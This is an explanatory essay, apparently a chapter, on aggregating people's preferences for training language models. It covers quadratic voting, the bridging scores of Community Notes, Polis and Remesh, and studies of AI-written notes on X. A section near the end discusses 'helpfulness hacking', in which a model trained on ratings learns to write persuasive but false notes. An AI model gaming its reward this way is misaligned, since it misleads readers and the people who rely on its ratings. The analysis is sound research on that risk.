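When each token buys one vote and only one option can win, a voter usually does best to put every token on a single option. If everyone in the weighted group with equal tokens had done so, the standard deviation of the most popular option's token share would have been about 0.49. It was 0.23, so many participants must have divided their tokens. They seem to have been describing their preferences instead of calculating how to win. This makes exaggeration less of a worry when little is at stake, but it also means that the equilibrium theorem may be a poor guide to how people vote.

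The experiment measured how people vote and what they think of voting, not how a model trained on the votes behaves. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the result.

### Collusion, fake accounts, wealth and uninformed voters

Georgescu and colleagues call collusion the most concerning disadvantage of quadratic voting, with or without a budget. Each extra vote costs a person more than the last, so a group can save by spreading votes among its members. Someone who casts 6 votes pays 36. If she and two friends cast 2 each, they pay 12 in total.

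A group that acts together can also buy more votes. Each member then counts the benefit to the whole group, so five people with equal stakes will each buy five times as many votes as they would alone. In a panel of 100 people that mirrors the running example, with M worth 0.6 to community A, M beats P by 29 to 22.4 when everyone votes independently. If five of A's 56 members act together, P's total rises to 30.4 and P wins.

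Credits limit how much a group can spend but don't prevent vote trading. Suppose two people each care about a different question. If each spends all her credits on her own question, it gets 10 votes. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two questions, each person casts about 7 votes on each question, for a total of about 14 per question.

One reply is that such groups are hard to hold together. The two friends who cast 2 votes each spent 4 credits apiece on something they may not want. Georgescu and colleagues therefore count collusion as beneficial only if no member ends up worse off and at least one gains. With a secret ballot, a member of a vote-trading deal can also break it by spending all her credits on her own question while the other keeps to it. Georgescu and colleagues also cite work by Weyl that found quadratic voting somewhat robust to certain forms of collusion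 and fraud. These replies are more convincing for strangers than for communities, whose members already share goals and trust each other.

A person with fake accounts can get the benefits of collusion on her own. When votes cost money, ten accounts let her cast ten times as many votes for ten times the price, instead of a hundred times. When every account gets equal credits, ten accounts have ten times the influence of one, as in an ordinary election. Quadratic voting with credits therefore needs the same identity checks as any other vote, but quadratic voting with money needs them more than a fixed-price market does, because splitting a purchase in such a market saves nothing.

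Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of unequal wealth without removing it. In Sharma and colleagues' unequal groups, a favoured participant had on average 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. If everyone spends all their tokens on one option, the favoured fifth of participants casts 80% of the votes under weighted voting and 50% under quadratic voting. Giving everyone equal tokens removes this advantage but ignores real differences in how much people care.

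The remaining objection is that voters can feel strongly without being well informed. A voter may buy many votes for a response that would mislead her, and the rule counts them like anyone else's. Monroe and Waggoner propose separating what people want from what they predict. Participants first forecast how each option would affect people who have no vote, and the organiser pays them according to their accuracy. In the quadratic vote that follows, simulated voters represent the outsiders' predicted interests. For a language model, participants might forecast how many readers each response would leave with a false belief, and the developer could later check these forecasts with a survey.

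Forecasts help only with effects that someone can eventually measure. Monroe and Waggoner also assume that voters know their own interests from the start. They say their mechanism could be used when voters learn about those interests from the forecasts, but they leave open how voters would then behave. A voter who is wrong about what is good for her can still sincerely cast a large vote against her own interests.

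## How bridging scores are calculated

A bridging score gives approval of a response more weight when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other. Quadratic voting, by contrast, gives more weight to people who care more.

The idea of bridging comes from social media. Platforms usually rank posts by engagement, such as likes, replies and shares, so a post can do well by pleasing one side and angering the other. In a 2022 report called *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Aviv Ovadya proposed rewarding content that wins approval across such divides. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) quote the definition of this approach as ranking that rewards behaviour that "leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even when the topic may be divisive". They worked at Twitter, which was building such a system at the same time.

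Any bridging score needs a way to tell who usually disagrees with whom. Community Notes infers this from past ratings, Polis sorts people into clusters, and Remesh uses groups the organiser chooses in advance.

### Community Notes

Community Notes is the crowdsourced fact-checking system of X (formerly Twitter), launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". At first, a note qualified if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. One large group could reach that level on its own, and raters tended to favour notes from their own side. Community Notes switched to a bridging score on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

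The new method predicts every rating, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- μ is the global mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's intercept, which is high for a lenient rater and low for a strict one.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the rater's and the note's factors, meaning their positions on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative if they are on opposite sides.
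- iₙ is the note's intercept, the approval that the other terms don't explain. This is the note's score.

Nobody enters the raters' politics. The system finds all these numbers together by minimising

Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 · (Σ iᵤ² + Σ iₙ²) + 0.03 · (Σ fᵤ² + Σ fₙ²)

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) took the two penalty weights from X's published code, which penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors. When either could explain a note's approval, the fit therefore relies mostly on the factors. Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that a note therefore needs universal appeal to get a high intercept. They also propose training language models on this score.

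An invented example shows how the factors account for one-sided approval. Suppose μ is 0.5, no rater is unusually lenient or strict, and raters fall into two sides, with factors of 1 and −1. Ten people rate a note. If the raters' numbers are held fixed, the note's best-fitting values are as follows.

| Ratings | Share rating it helpful | Note's factor | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from each side, all helpful | 100% | 0.00 | 0.49 |
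| Five from each side, helpful only from the first | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Nine helpful from the first side, one unhelpful from the second | 90% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Nine from the first side and one from the second, all helpful | 100% | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Ten from the first side, all helpful | 100% | 0.42 | 0.08 |

In the second row, a factor of 0.5 predicts a rating of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from the first side and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the other. These predictions match every rating, so the intercept is zero. The same factor fits the third row, so that note also scores zero, even though its 90% approval would have met the old threshold.

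Nobody from the second side rated the note in the last row, so the data cannot show whether it appeals to everyone or only to people on the first side. How the model divides the approval between these two explanations therefore depends on the penalties, which here attribute five sixths of it to the factor. With equal penalties, the score would be about 0.25.

Once the factors are known, the score is close to a simple average. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, write it as

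iₙ = Σ (rating − μ − iᵤ − fᵤ · fₙ) / (number of ratings + 0.15)

where the 0.15 is the penalty weight and pulls notes with few ratings towards zero. They object that this average gives careless raters as much influence as careful ones. Their alternative gives more weight to raters whose adjusted ratings agree more closely with the estimated quality of notes. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard method's accuracy. With no independent measure of a note's quality, however, such tests can only check the scores against other ratings.

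A single rating can still have a large effect. The third and fourth rows differ only in the rating from one person on the second side, which moves the score from 0.00 to 0.48. Requiring more evidence partly addresses this. According to Bertani and colleagues, a note needs at least five ratings to get a label, and a rater's votes count only after she has rated ten notes.

A note meets X's score threshold for publication at 0.40 or above, a figure that *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) also gives. Bertani and colleagues report that X labels a note "not helpful" if it scores −0.08 or lower. A high score is no longer enough for publication. Andreou and Sirivianos describe further conditions, including that the note's factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that appeal much more to one side. X also runs versions of the model for particular topics and groups of raters.

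In surveys by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users with different political affiliations found notes selected by the bridging score more helpful than notes selected by a supermajority vote. People who saw the selected notes were also less likely to share the posts. Bertani and colleagues asked ten evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the switch to bridging and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155). The bridging score left more notes without a label than majority voting did.

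### More than one divide

The Community Notes formula places everyone on a single scale. Two people at the same point may still disagree about something the scale doesn't measure, and a note that both find helpful gets no credit for bridging that disagreement.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one scale is enough by fitting the basic model to X's public data with different numbers of factors. On ratings held back from a set of about 56 million, the prediction error was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second factor therefore captures a real pattern, while the third adds almost nothing. They interpret the first factor as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as public health agencies.

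They also checked whether the second factor merely records a note's subject. Raters' positions on that factor, learned from notes on eight other topics, improved predictions of how the same people would rate notes about COVID and Ukraine. This shows that a second viewpoint carries over between topics, but not that this viewpoint is trust in institutions.

Goyal and colleagues defend the single scale on the grounds that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US Congress votes, and that extra factors might fit noise because a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of all notes. The held-out test addresses much of the concern about noise, because fitting noise in one set of ratings doesn't help to predict another.

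X is also less likely to publish notes that divide people on the second factor. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divide left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second factor and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The notes that divided people most get a low intercept whether the model has one factor or two, so the missing factor doesn't explain the whole gap, and adding it without changing the rule would leave those notes unpublished.

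With a second factor, X could either require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the current rule, or accept agreement across either one, which would be looser. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open.

### Polis and Remesh

Polis is an online platform for public consultations, which informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing. Participants submit short comments and vote on whether they agree with other people's. The software fills in missing votes with each comment's average, reduces everyone's votes to a position on a two-dimensional map, and groups people who are close together into clusters. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the shares of each cluster that approve a comment, its score is their product:

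Polis score = a₁ · a₂ · … · aₖ

If 80% of each of two clusters approve a comment, it scores 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). If any cluster rejects it completely, it scores zero. In practice, Polis adds one approval and one disapproval to each cluster's votes, so a cluster in which eight of ten people approve has an approval rate of 9/12, or 0.75. This prevents a few votes from producing a rate of exactly zero or one.

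Remesh, which the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, usually starts from groups that the organiser has named, such as Israelis and Palestinians. Its score is the lowest approval rate in any group:

Remesh score = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

Raising approval in a group that already likes the comment increases the Polis score but does nothing for the Remesh score.

Both formulas can measure only the divides that the groups represent. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) consider this the formulas' main weakness, since a population that splits one way over taxes may split another way over religion. Community Notes avoids fixed groups by placing people on a continuous scale, but the previous results showed that a single scale has a similar limitation.

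### Axioms for bridging

Blair and colleagues define groups by which comments participants approve. Each comment y divides participants into those who approve it and those who don't. Another comment, x, bridges that divide if both groups approve x at a high rate.

The smallest example has six voters. Voters 1 to 4 approve comment x, voters 1 and 5 approve comment y, and voter 6 approves neither. The table shows each comment's scores under the Polis and Remesh formulas, with voters grouped by whether they approve the other comment.

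| Comment | Approval among those who approve the other | Approval among those who don't | Polis | Remesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| y | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

A mean split function repeats this for every comment and takes the average. With m comments,

B(x) = (1/m) · Σ b(x, y)

where the sum runs over all comments y, and b(x, y) scores how well x bridges the divide over y. Under Polis or Remesh, a comment always scores zero on its own divide, because nobody who disapproves of it also approves of it. The overall scores of x are therefore 3/16 with the Polis formula and 1/4 with Remesh's.

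Blair and colleagues derive this structure from three axioms:

- Election additivity: if the same people vote on two sets of comments, a comment's score for the combined set is the average of its scores for the two sets, weighted by the number of comments in each.
- Anonymity, as for voting rules: it makes no difference who cast which votes.
- Homogeneity: replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies changes nothing.

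They prove that a bridging function satisfies all three if and only if it is a mean split function. In the proof, applying additivity repeatedly reduces the score to an average of separate comparisons between x and one other comment, y. Anonymity means each comparison can depend only on how many people approve both comments, only x, only y, or neither. Homogeneity means only the proportions matter, and the approval rates and group sizes give exactly those proportions.

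Anonymity and homogeneity are mild conditions that most voting rules meet. Additivity is more debatable because it excludes methods that use patterns across many comments, such as clustering and the Community Notes model. It also lets repetition affect the result. If 20 people submit nearly the same comment, the divide over that comment counts 20 times in the average. Mean split functions therefore conflict with the aim behind independence of clones.

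Blair and colleagues expect contentious issues to attract more comments, so the number of comments would roughly reflect an issue's importance. They also suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic comments. The number of comments would be a weaker guide to importance if a language model wrote them, because many would be near-copies.

An average can also hide failure on an important divide, because a response that bridges many minor disagreements could score well even if one side of a bitter dispute rejects it completely.

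### Two ways to measure an even split

The three axioms leave the choice of b open, and the Polis and Remesh formulas define broad support differently. Suppose a population of 100 is split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 people approve a comment. Remesh's score is highest if 60% of each group approve, or 42 people from the larger group and 18 from the smaller. The Remesh score is then 0.60, and the Polis score is 0.36.

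The Polis score rises to 0.43 if the approvers are 30 people from each group, even though only 43% of the larger group approve. Polis rewards equal numbers of approvers from each group, while Remesh rewards equal approval rates. Blair and colleagues call the Polis idea connectivity, because equal numbers give the most pairs of approvers from opposite groups. They call the Remesh idea proportionality.

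Proportionality is easier to defend for a response that everyone must receive. In this case, the Polis formula ranks a comment that most of the larger group reject above one that a majority of both groups approve.

Blair and colleagues propose one family of scores for each idea. For connectivity they propose pairwise disagreement. If w is the first group's share of the population, then

b = 4 · (w · a₁) · ((1 − w) · a₂)

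The bridging score of a comment x is proportional to the number of pairs of its approvers who come from opposite groups. If each comment's votes define the groups in turn and the scores are averaged, the result is proportional to the total disagreement among pairs of people who approve x, where a pair's disagreement is the share of comments on which they vote differently. This average is close to the everyday meaning of bridging, and nobody has to define the groups by hand.

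Pairwise disagreement corrects an oddity in the Polis formula. If 30 people approve from each of two groups, Polis gives 0.43 when the groups have 70 and 30 members but 0.36 when each has 50. The only difference is that the 40 people who disapprove all belong to the larger group in the first case and are split evenly between the groups in the second. One could argue that opposition from both groups is worse than opposition from one, or that a large, united group of dissatisfied people deserves a veto. Pairwise disagreement reflects neither argument and gives 0.36 in both cases.

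It is the only formula, up to a constant multiplier, that does this, ranks comments in the same order as Polis whenever the group sizes are fixed, and quadruples when the two groups have the same approval rate and that rate doubles.

For proportionality, Blair and colleagues propose the p-mean:

b = (w · a₁ᵖ + (1 − w) · a₂ᵖ)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1

At p = 1, the formula gives the share of the whole population that approves, regardless of how the approvers are split between the groups. Lower values of p give more weight to the group with less approval. The formula approaches the weighted geometric mean, a₁^w · a₂^(1−w), as p approaches 0, and Remesh's minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. If utilities replace approval rates, the formula also covers the maximin and Nash welfare functions.

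The table compares the formulas for 60 approvers among 100 people.

| Approvers | Polis | Remesh | Pairwise disagreement | p-mean, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 70 and 18 of 30 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 30 of 70 and 30 of 30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 30 of 50 and 30 of 50 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Pairwise disagreement still ranks the second row above the first, as Polis does. A developer who objects to that ranking needs a p-mean, and must then decide how much a gain in one group can make up for a loss in the other.

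### Tests on votes in France and Seattle

Blair and colleagues compared the methods on votes from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which people marked every candidate they approved of. The data were complete and covered 2,597 voters and 16 candidates in 2002, and 2,836 voters and 12 candidates in 2007. The researchers used the minimum (p = −∞) for the p-mean and, for Polis, its clusters and product formula.

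In 2007, pairwise disagreement and the p-mean both ranked François Bayrou first. Bayrou was a centrist with 47% approval among voters. The Polis method ranked him 11th and put Arlette Laguiller first. This result is hard to defend on any view of bridging, because Bayrou had a higher approval rate and more varied supporters than Laguiller. Blair and colleagues attribute it to the particular clusters that the software found.

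For the 2002 French presidential election, pairwise disagreement selected Lionel Jospin, who had 40% approval, while the other two methods selected Jean-Pierre Chevènement, who had 30% approval but more varied supporters. Which result is better is a matter of judgement, because the definition of bridging doesn't specify how much approval a developer should give up for variety.

The researchers then deleted votes to imitate a real consultation, where most people see only some of the comments. They compared each method's ranking with the one it produced from the complete data. The rankings from pairwise disagreement and the p-mean remained stable, but the Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half of the votes were available. When they simulated how Polis chooses which comments to show, the Polis ranking at low response rates was negatively correlated with its ranking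 from the complete data.

This matters because the median Polis dataset in the public collection the experiment used contains only 15.5% of the possible votes. However, the experiment measures whether a method gives consistent answers, not whether those answers are good. It also clustered people only once, whereas the real Polis software updates its clusters as votes arrive.

The third dataset came from a Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters, 54 comments and 15.7% of the possible votes. Each method chose a different comment:

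- Pairwise disagreement chose a statement that income inequality needs action and that the policy is a good but imperfect start (72% approval).
- The p-mean chose one that no business should pay less than a livable wage (63%).
- The Polis method chose a warning that prices would rise and customers might spend less (59%).

The comment selected using the p-mean had more approval and more varied supporters than the one selected using the Polis method. We can't tell from these percentages which comment would have had the broadest support if everyone had voted on all of them, so the example illustrates the methods but doesn't show which is better.

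### Where approval begins

Polis, Remesh and both proposals by Blair and colleagues take approvals as input. Each person must therefore turn her opinion of a response into a yes or a no, and a small change in her threshold for approval can decide the outcome.

In the running example, suppose people approve any response with a utility of at least 0.4. Raising that threshold to 0.5 changes only one community's approvals.

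| Community | Share of the population | Approves at 0.4 | Approves at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | P and M | P |
| B | 30% | M and Q | M and Q |
| C | 14% | M and Q | M and Q |

With the three communities as groups, the minimum rule gives M a score of 1 at the lower threshold, because everyone approves it, and gives P and Q a score of 0. At the higher threshold, every response scores 0 even though nobody's utilities have changed, because A rejects M and Q while B and C reject P.

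The Polis product, without its small adjustment, gives the same scores. Pairwise disagreement also falls to zero for every response, because only B and C still approve M, and they now vote the same way on everything.

The jump is so large because everyone in a community has the same utilities. If the values A's members placed on M were instead spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, M would score 0.5 at the lower threshold and 0.25 at the higher one, and would stay ahead of P and Q at both. In a varied community, changing the threshold therefore affects the ranking less than the scores themselves, but it could still change which responses are published under a rule that requires a fixed minimum score.

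The wording of the question affects whether people approve a statement. Someone may say she could accept M but not that she agrees with it. People also differ in how readily they approve anything, and neither Polis nor Remesh corrects for this. The rater intercept in Community Notes does, but it can't distinguish a strict rater from one who dislikes most notes because few of them serve her community.

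The middle rating in Community Notes also makes the score change more gradually. Under the settings from the earlier example, A is on one side and B and C are on the other, and 100 people who mirror the population rate M. If B and C's members call M helpful, it scores 0.50 when A's members also call it helpful, 0.25 when they call it somewhat helpful, and 0 when they call it unhelpful. Only the first score passes X's threshold of 0.40, so M would remain unpublished if A's members called it somewhat helpful.

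## Bridging scores as a reward for language models

Community Notes applies its bridging score to existing notes. Li and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), which would use the same score as a reward to train a language model to write notes that people on different sides will find helpful. Ordinary RLHF often relies on comparisons from a small group of labellers, whereas RLCF would use ratings from a large community of volunteers who often disagree.

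### How the reward would work

The language model writes a draft note, and a second model predicts how different types of rater would judge it. The developer puts these predicted ratings into the Community Notes formula and calculates the note's expected intercept, which is the approval that the raters' viewpoints and leniency don't explain. This intercept is the reward. Human volunteers would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones X publishes.

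A developer could instead train the second model to predict the final score directly. But predicting the ratings first shows which side is likely to reject a draft, and it lets the developer try a different bridging formula without collecting new ratings. The calculation is also simple if the raters' positions are fixed. The note's score is then a weighted sum of its ratings, so the second model only has to predict the average rating from each type of rater.

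The earlier example of two opposing sides, with a global mean of 0.5, shows what this reward favours. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average predicted ratings from the two sides. Leaving out the small penalties, the reward is

r = (a₁ + a₂)/2 − 0.5

| Draft | Average rating, first side | Average rating, second side | Reward | Lower of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
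| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.7 |

The size of each side doesn't affect the reward, so a large community can't win by outvoting a small one. But a gain on one side offsets an equal loss on the other, so draft 3 beats draft 4 even though the second side is split over draft 3. A developer who wanted to protect the less satisfied side would need a different formula, such as Remesh's minimum, which ranks draft 4 higher.

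In the running example, M scores 0.25 if community A's members find it only somewhat helpful, and P and Q score 0 because each pleases only one side. If the starting model writes all three equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy writes M 86% of the time and P and Q 7% each. The bridging score gives M a clear lead over P, up from a tiny one under pooled preferences.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model with bridging scores as the reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models with a method called "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback", but the feedback is citation counts. The team built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained a judge to pick the more cited paper in each pair. The accuracy of their 30-billion-parameter judge rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. A second model then learned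 to propose research ideas, and the reward for each idea was the share of comparisons it won against other ideas written for the same prompt.

A citation count includes approval from anyone, so a paper can rank highly because a single school of thought cites it heavily. A bridging score is designed to discount this kind of one-sided success.

### Choosing drafts and choosing principles

A developer can also use predicted ratings to choose among a language model's drafts, without training the model on those ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes one such system, Supernotes. A language model reads the existing notes on a post and writes several new ones. Another model estimates how likely a simulated jury of varied raters is to rate each draft helpful, and the system presents the draft with the highest estimate. Community Notes contributors rated the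 resulting notes as significantly more helpful than the best human-written ones.

Selection optimizes the score less strongly than training does. Suppose the model writes a certain kind of draft once in every 100 attempts, and this draft scores 0.25 while all others score 0. Picking the best of ten drafts produces it about 10% of the time, while training with β at 0.025 produces it 99.6% of the time. Training is the better method if the draft is a real improvement. But if the draft scores well only because the predictor is wrong about it, selection will rarely produce it, while training will make it the model's normal output. Success with Supernotes is therefore good evidence that the predicted ratings contain useful information, but weaker evidence that they would remain reliable as a training reward.

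An earlier project used bridging scores to choose the principles for training a model. In Collective Constitutional AI (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 US adults how a chatbot should behave. The participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted them into two clusters, and the researchers kept the statements with high support in both, as measured by the Polis product score. They rewrote these statements as a list of principles, known as a constitution. A language model then judged responses by those principles, and its judgments served as the training signal.

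About half of the public's constitution overlapped with one that Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than the one trained on Anthropic's version, and performed about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This shows that a developer can train a working model on principles chosen by a bridging score, but bridging may not have caused the reduction in bias, because the two constitutions also had different authors. Training another model on principles chosen by simple majority from the same votes would have tested whether bridging made the difference.

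The votes also had a more limited role than in RLCF. The Polis scores determined the principles once, before training started, so the model could not learn to write text that exploited the scores. It could still learn to exploit the language model that applied the principles.

### AI-written notes on X

In mid-2025 X began letting outside developers submit AI-written notes through an automated interface. Volunteers rate these notes alongside human-written ones, and the same bridging formula decides which appear. This is a large test of whether AI-written text can win approval across political divides, although as far as anyone outside X can tell, most of the models writing the notes weren't trained with RLCF.

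For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. One language model, Grok-4-fast, searched for evidence, and another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. Li and Bakker adjusted the prompts by hand and filtered out notes that sounded opinionated. They neither trained the models on the bridging score nor used it to choose between drafts.

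*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. X doesn't disclose which models these accounts use, so some of the models could have been trained on ratings. One operator, nathanpmyoung, describes a simpler system in *World's First AI Community Note*. Claude Sonnet 4 follows a prompt, and a series of filters removes unsuitable notes, such as replies to sarcastic posts.

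A third study concerns Collaborative Notes, which X launched in February 2026. X's own model, Grok, writes the drafts, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). Volunteers rate each draft and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written up to 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts. X uses the bridging score to help decide when Grok revises a note and whether to show it. The feedback changes the note's text, but the study does not describe training Grok on the score.

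The three studies disagree about how often X shows AI-written notes to the public.

| Study | AI-written | Human-written | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | – |
| R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% | – |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

The last two rows compare notes on different posts. AI writers can only write about posts they classify as misleading, and operators can tell them to avoid difficult cases. Human volunteers write about whatever they like, including a lot of cryptocurrency spam. The choice of posts could therefore partly explain the higher rate for AI-written notes.

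Li and Bakker avoided much of this problem by comparing human and AI notes on the same posts, but their comparison had another problem. X let the AI writer see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes, and the bridging formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

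They therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes passed the threshold, a difference that could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings matched 71% of the time. When they differed, the AI note got the better rating in 54.4% of cases. The AI writer did as well as the volunteers and probably slightly better, but its advantage is much smaller than R Street's figures suggest.

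The advantage also depended on the rater's politics. The researchers estimated the gap between AI and human notes on a rating scale from 0 to 1, allowing for differences between individual raters and notes.

| Raters | Estimated advantage of AI notes |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.012 |

Li and Bakker describe this as more positive ratings across the political spectrum. That is a generous reading, because right-leaning raters hardly distinguished between AI and human notes. In their main model, which uses each rater's exact position instead of three groups, the AI notes' advantage disappears at about 0.55 on the right and −1 on the left. Beyond those points, the model predicts that raters prefer human notes. The formula can still give AI notes a higher bridging score because it averages the two sides, so an improvement on the left raises the average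 even if the right is indifferent.

Collaborative notes did much worse, but this may reflect how people rated them more than the quality of the text. They attracted a median of five raters, the minimum for calculating a score, compared with 12 for AI-written notes and 23 for human-written ones. Each new version counted as a new note, and only 41% of those who rated the first version came back to rate the second. Of the posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other kind of note, so these posts may have been less visible or harder to correct.

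Feedback seemed to improve the drafts. The final versions scored higher than the first ones, and notes that went through more revisions improved more. Suggestions from raters with strongly partisan positions were associated with smaller improvements. The overall improvement is encouraging for RLCF because it suggests that a language model can use comments from a divided community to write something more widely acceptable. However, the analysis of which suggestions helped covers only 285 revisions, and volunteers chose which drafts to comment on.

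### Bridging in social media feeds

Ovadya's original proposal was about ranking posts in a feed, where there is less evidence than for notes. The closest large experiment reordered feeds by a different measure. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down for some participants and up for others. This changed feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

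The experiment shows that feed ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't test bridging directly, because the researchers ranked posts by their content rather than by who approved of them. A post without hostility could still appeal to only one side, and people on both sides might approve of an angry post about a common enemy.

### Persuasive notes that are false

A model trained to get high ratings might learn to write notes that are convincing but untrue. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to get worse as models become better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

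Bridging gives some protection against falsehoods that appeal to only one side, because the formula attributes one-sided approval to viewpoint, but it doesn't protect against errors that both sides share. Suppose both sides overestimate how well a medicine works. A note that repeats the mistake gets an average rating of 0.9 from each side, and an accurate note gets 0.75. Their rewards are 0.40 and 0.25. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the ratio of the false note's probability to the accurate note's by about 20.

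So far, AI-written notes on X don't appear to be less accurate than human ones. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who found fault with a note could give a reason. On average, they marked 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes as incorrect, a difference that could be due to chance. The sources cited in AI notes were also slightly more reliable, scoring 3.48 for factual reporting on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.21 for those in human notes. But the service that rated the sources covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes, and a reliable source may not support the claim that cites it.

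Neither measure is an independent check of whether the notes were true, because raters fooled by a note wouldn't mark it as incorrect. Testing for helpfulness hacking would require experts to check a sample of highly rated notes without seeing the ratings, ideally at several stages of training.

The systems on X also faced much weaker pressure to maximise ratings than RLCF would create, so their record is weak evidence of what a trained model would do. Li and colleagues support their concern by citing *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, a 2025 paper by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues.

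Li and colleagues suggest having two AI systems debate a note to help raters judge it, with one looking for errors and misused sources and the other defending the note. This would help if flaws are easier to recognise once pointed out. It would help less when raters share a misconception, since they might side with the debater that confirms what they already believe.

### Bland convergence

Li and colleagues also predict that a model trained only on the expected intercept would quickly settle on an "optimally inoffensive" style. Their reasoning is similar to the case against the Borda count. A sharp sentence may gain approval from some raters and lose it from others, so a cautious one that neither side has reason to object to is safer. Once the model finds a style that reliably scores well, the reward does not encourage it to try another.

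The AI notes on X have some of the expected neutral style but don't lack substance as much as expected, which suggests that a note can be neutral in tone and still contradict a post directly. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who found fault with a note called it argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time for AI notes and 22.3% for human notes. AI notes also scored lower on an automated measure of toxicity. However, they were more negative in tone and longer, averaging 36 words compared with 27 for human notes. Raters were about as likely to say that AI notes missed key points (38.4%) as that human notes did (39.0%).

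This evidence is about individual notes, so it doesn't show whether AI notes as a group converge. A thousand notes could each be specific and well sourced and still have the same structure, cite the same few news agencies and reflect the same idea of what counts as relevant context. Measuring convergence would require comparing the variety of AI notes with that of human notes on the same posts, which none of the three studies did.

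Revision appears to remove some kinds of content. De and colleagues found that Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a note's sources but only 1.2% of those that expressed moral or personal opinions. Leaving out such opinions is sensible in a fact-check, but it would be a more serious loss in a chatbot that answers questions about abortion or immigration, where people often disagree about values.

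Li and colleagues suggest countering convergence with an extra reward for notes with a new style, framing or line of research. It is hard to reward only useful variety, because a model can easily earn the bonus with unusual wording while making the same points every time. A large bonus could also lead the model to write strange notes that raters dislike.

### Silence where nothing bridges

On some subjects, no available text wins approval from both sides. Community Notes then shows nothing, even if a majority of raters found a note helpful. X has a separate filter that holds back notes whose early ratings divide sharply by viewpoint.

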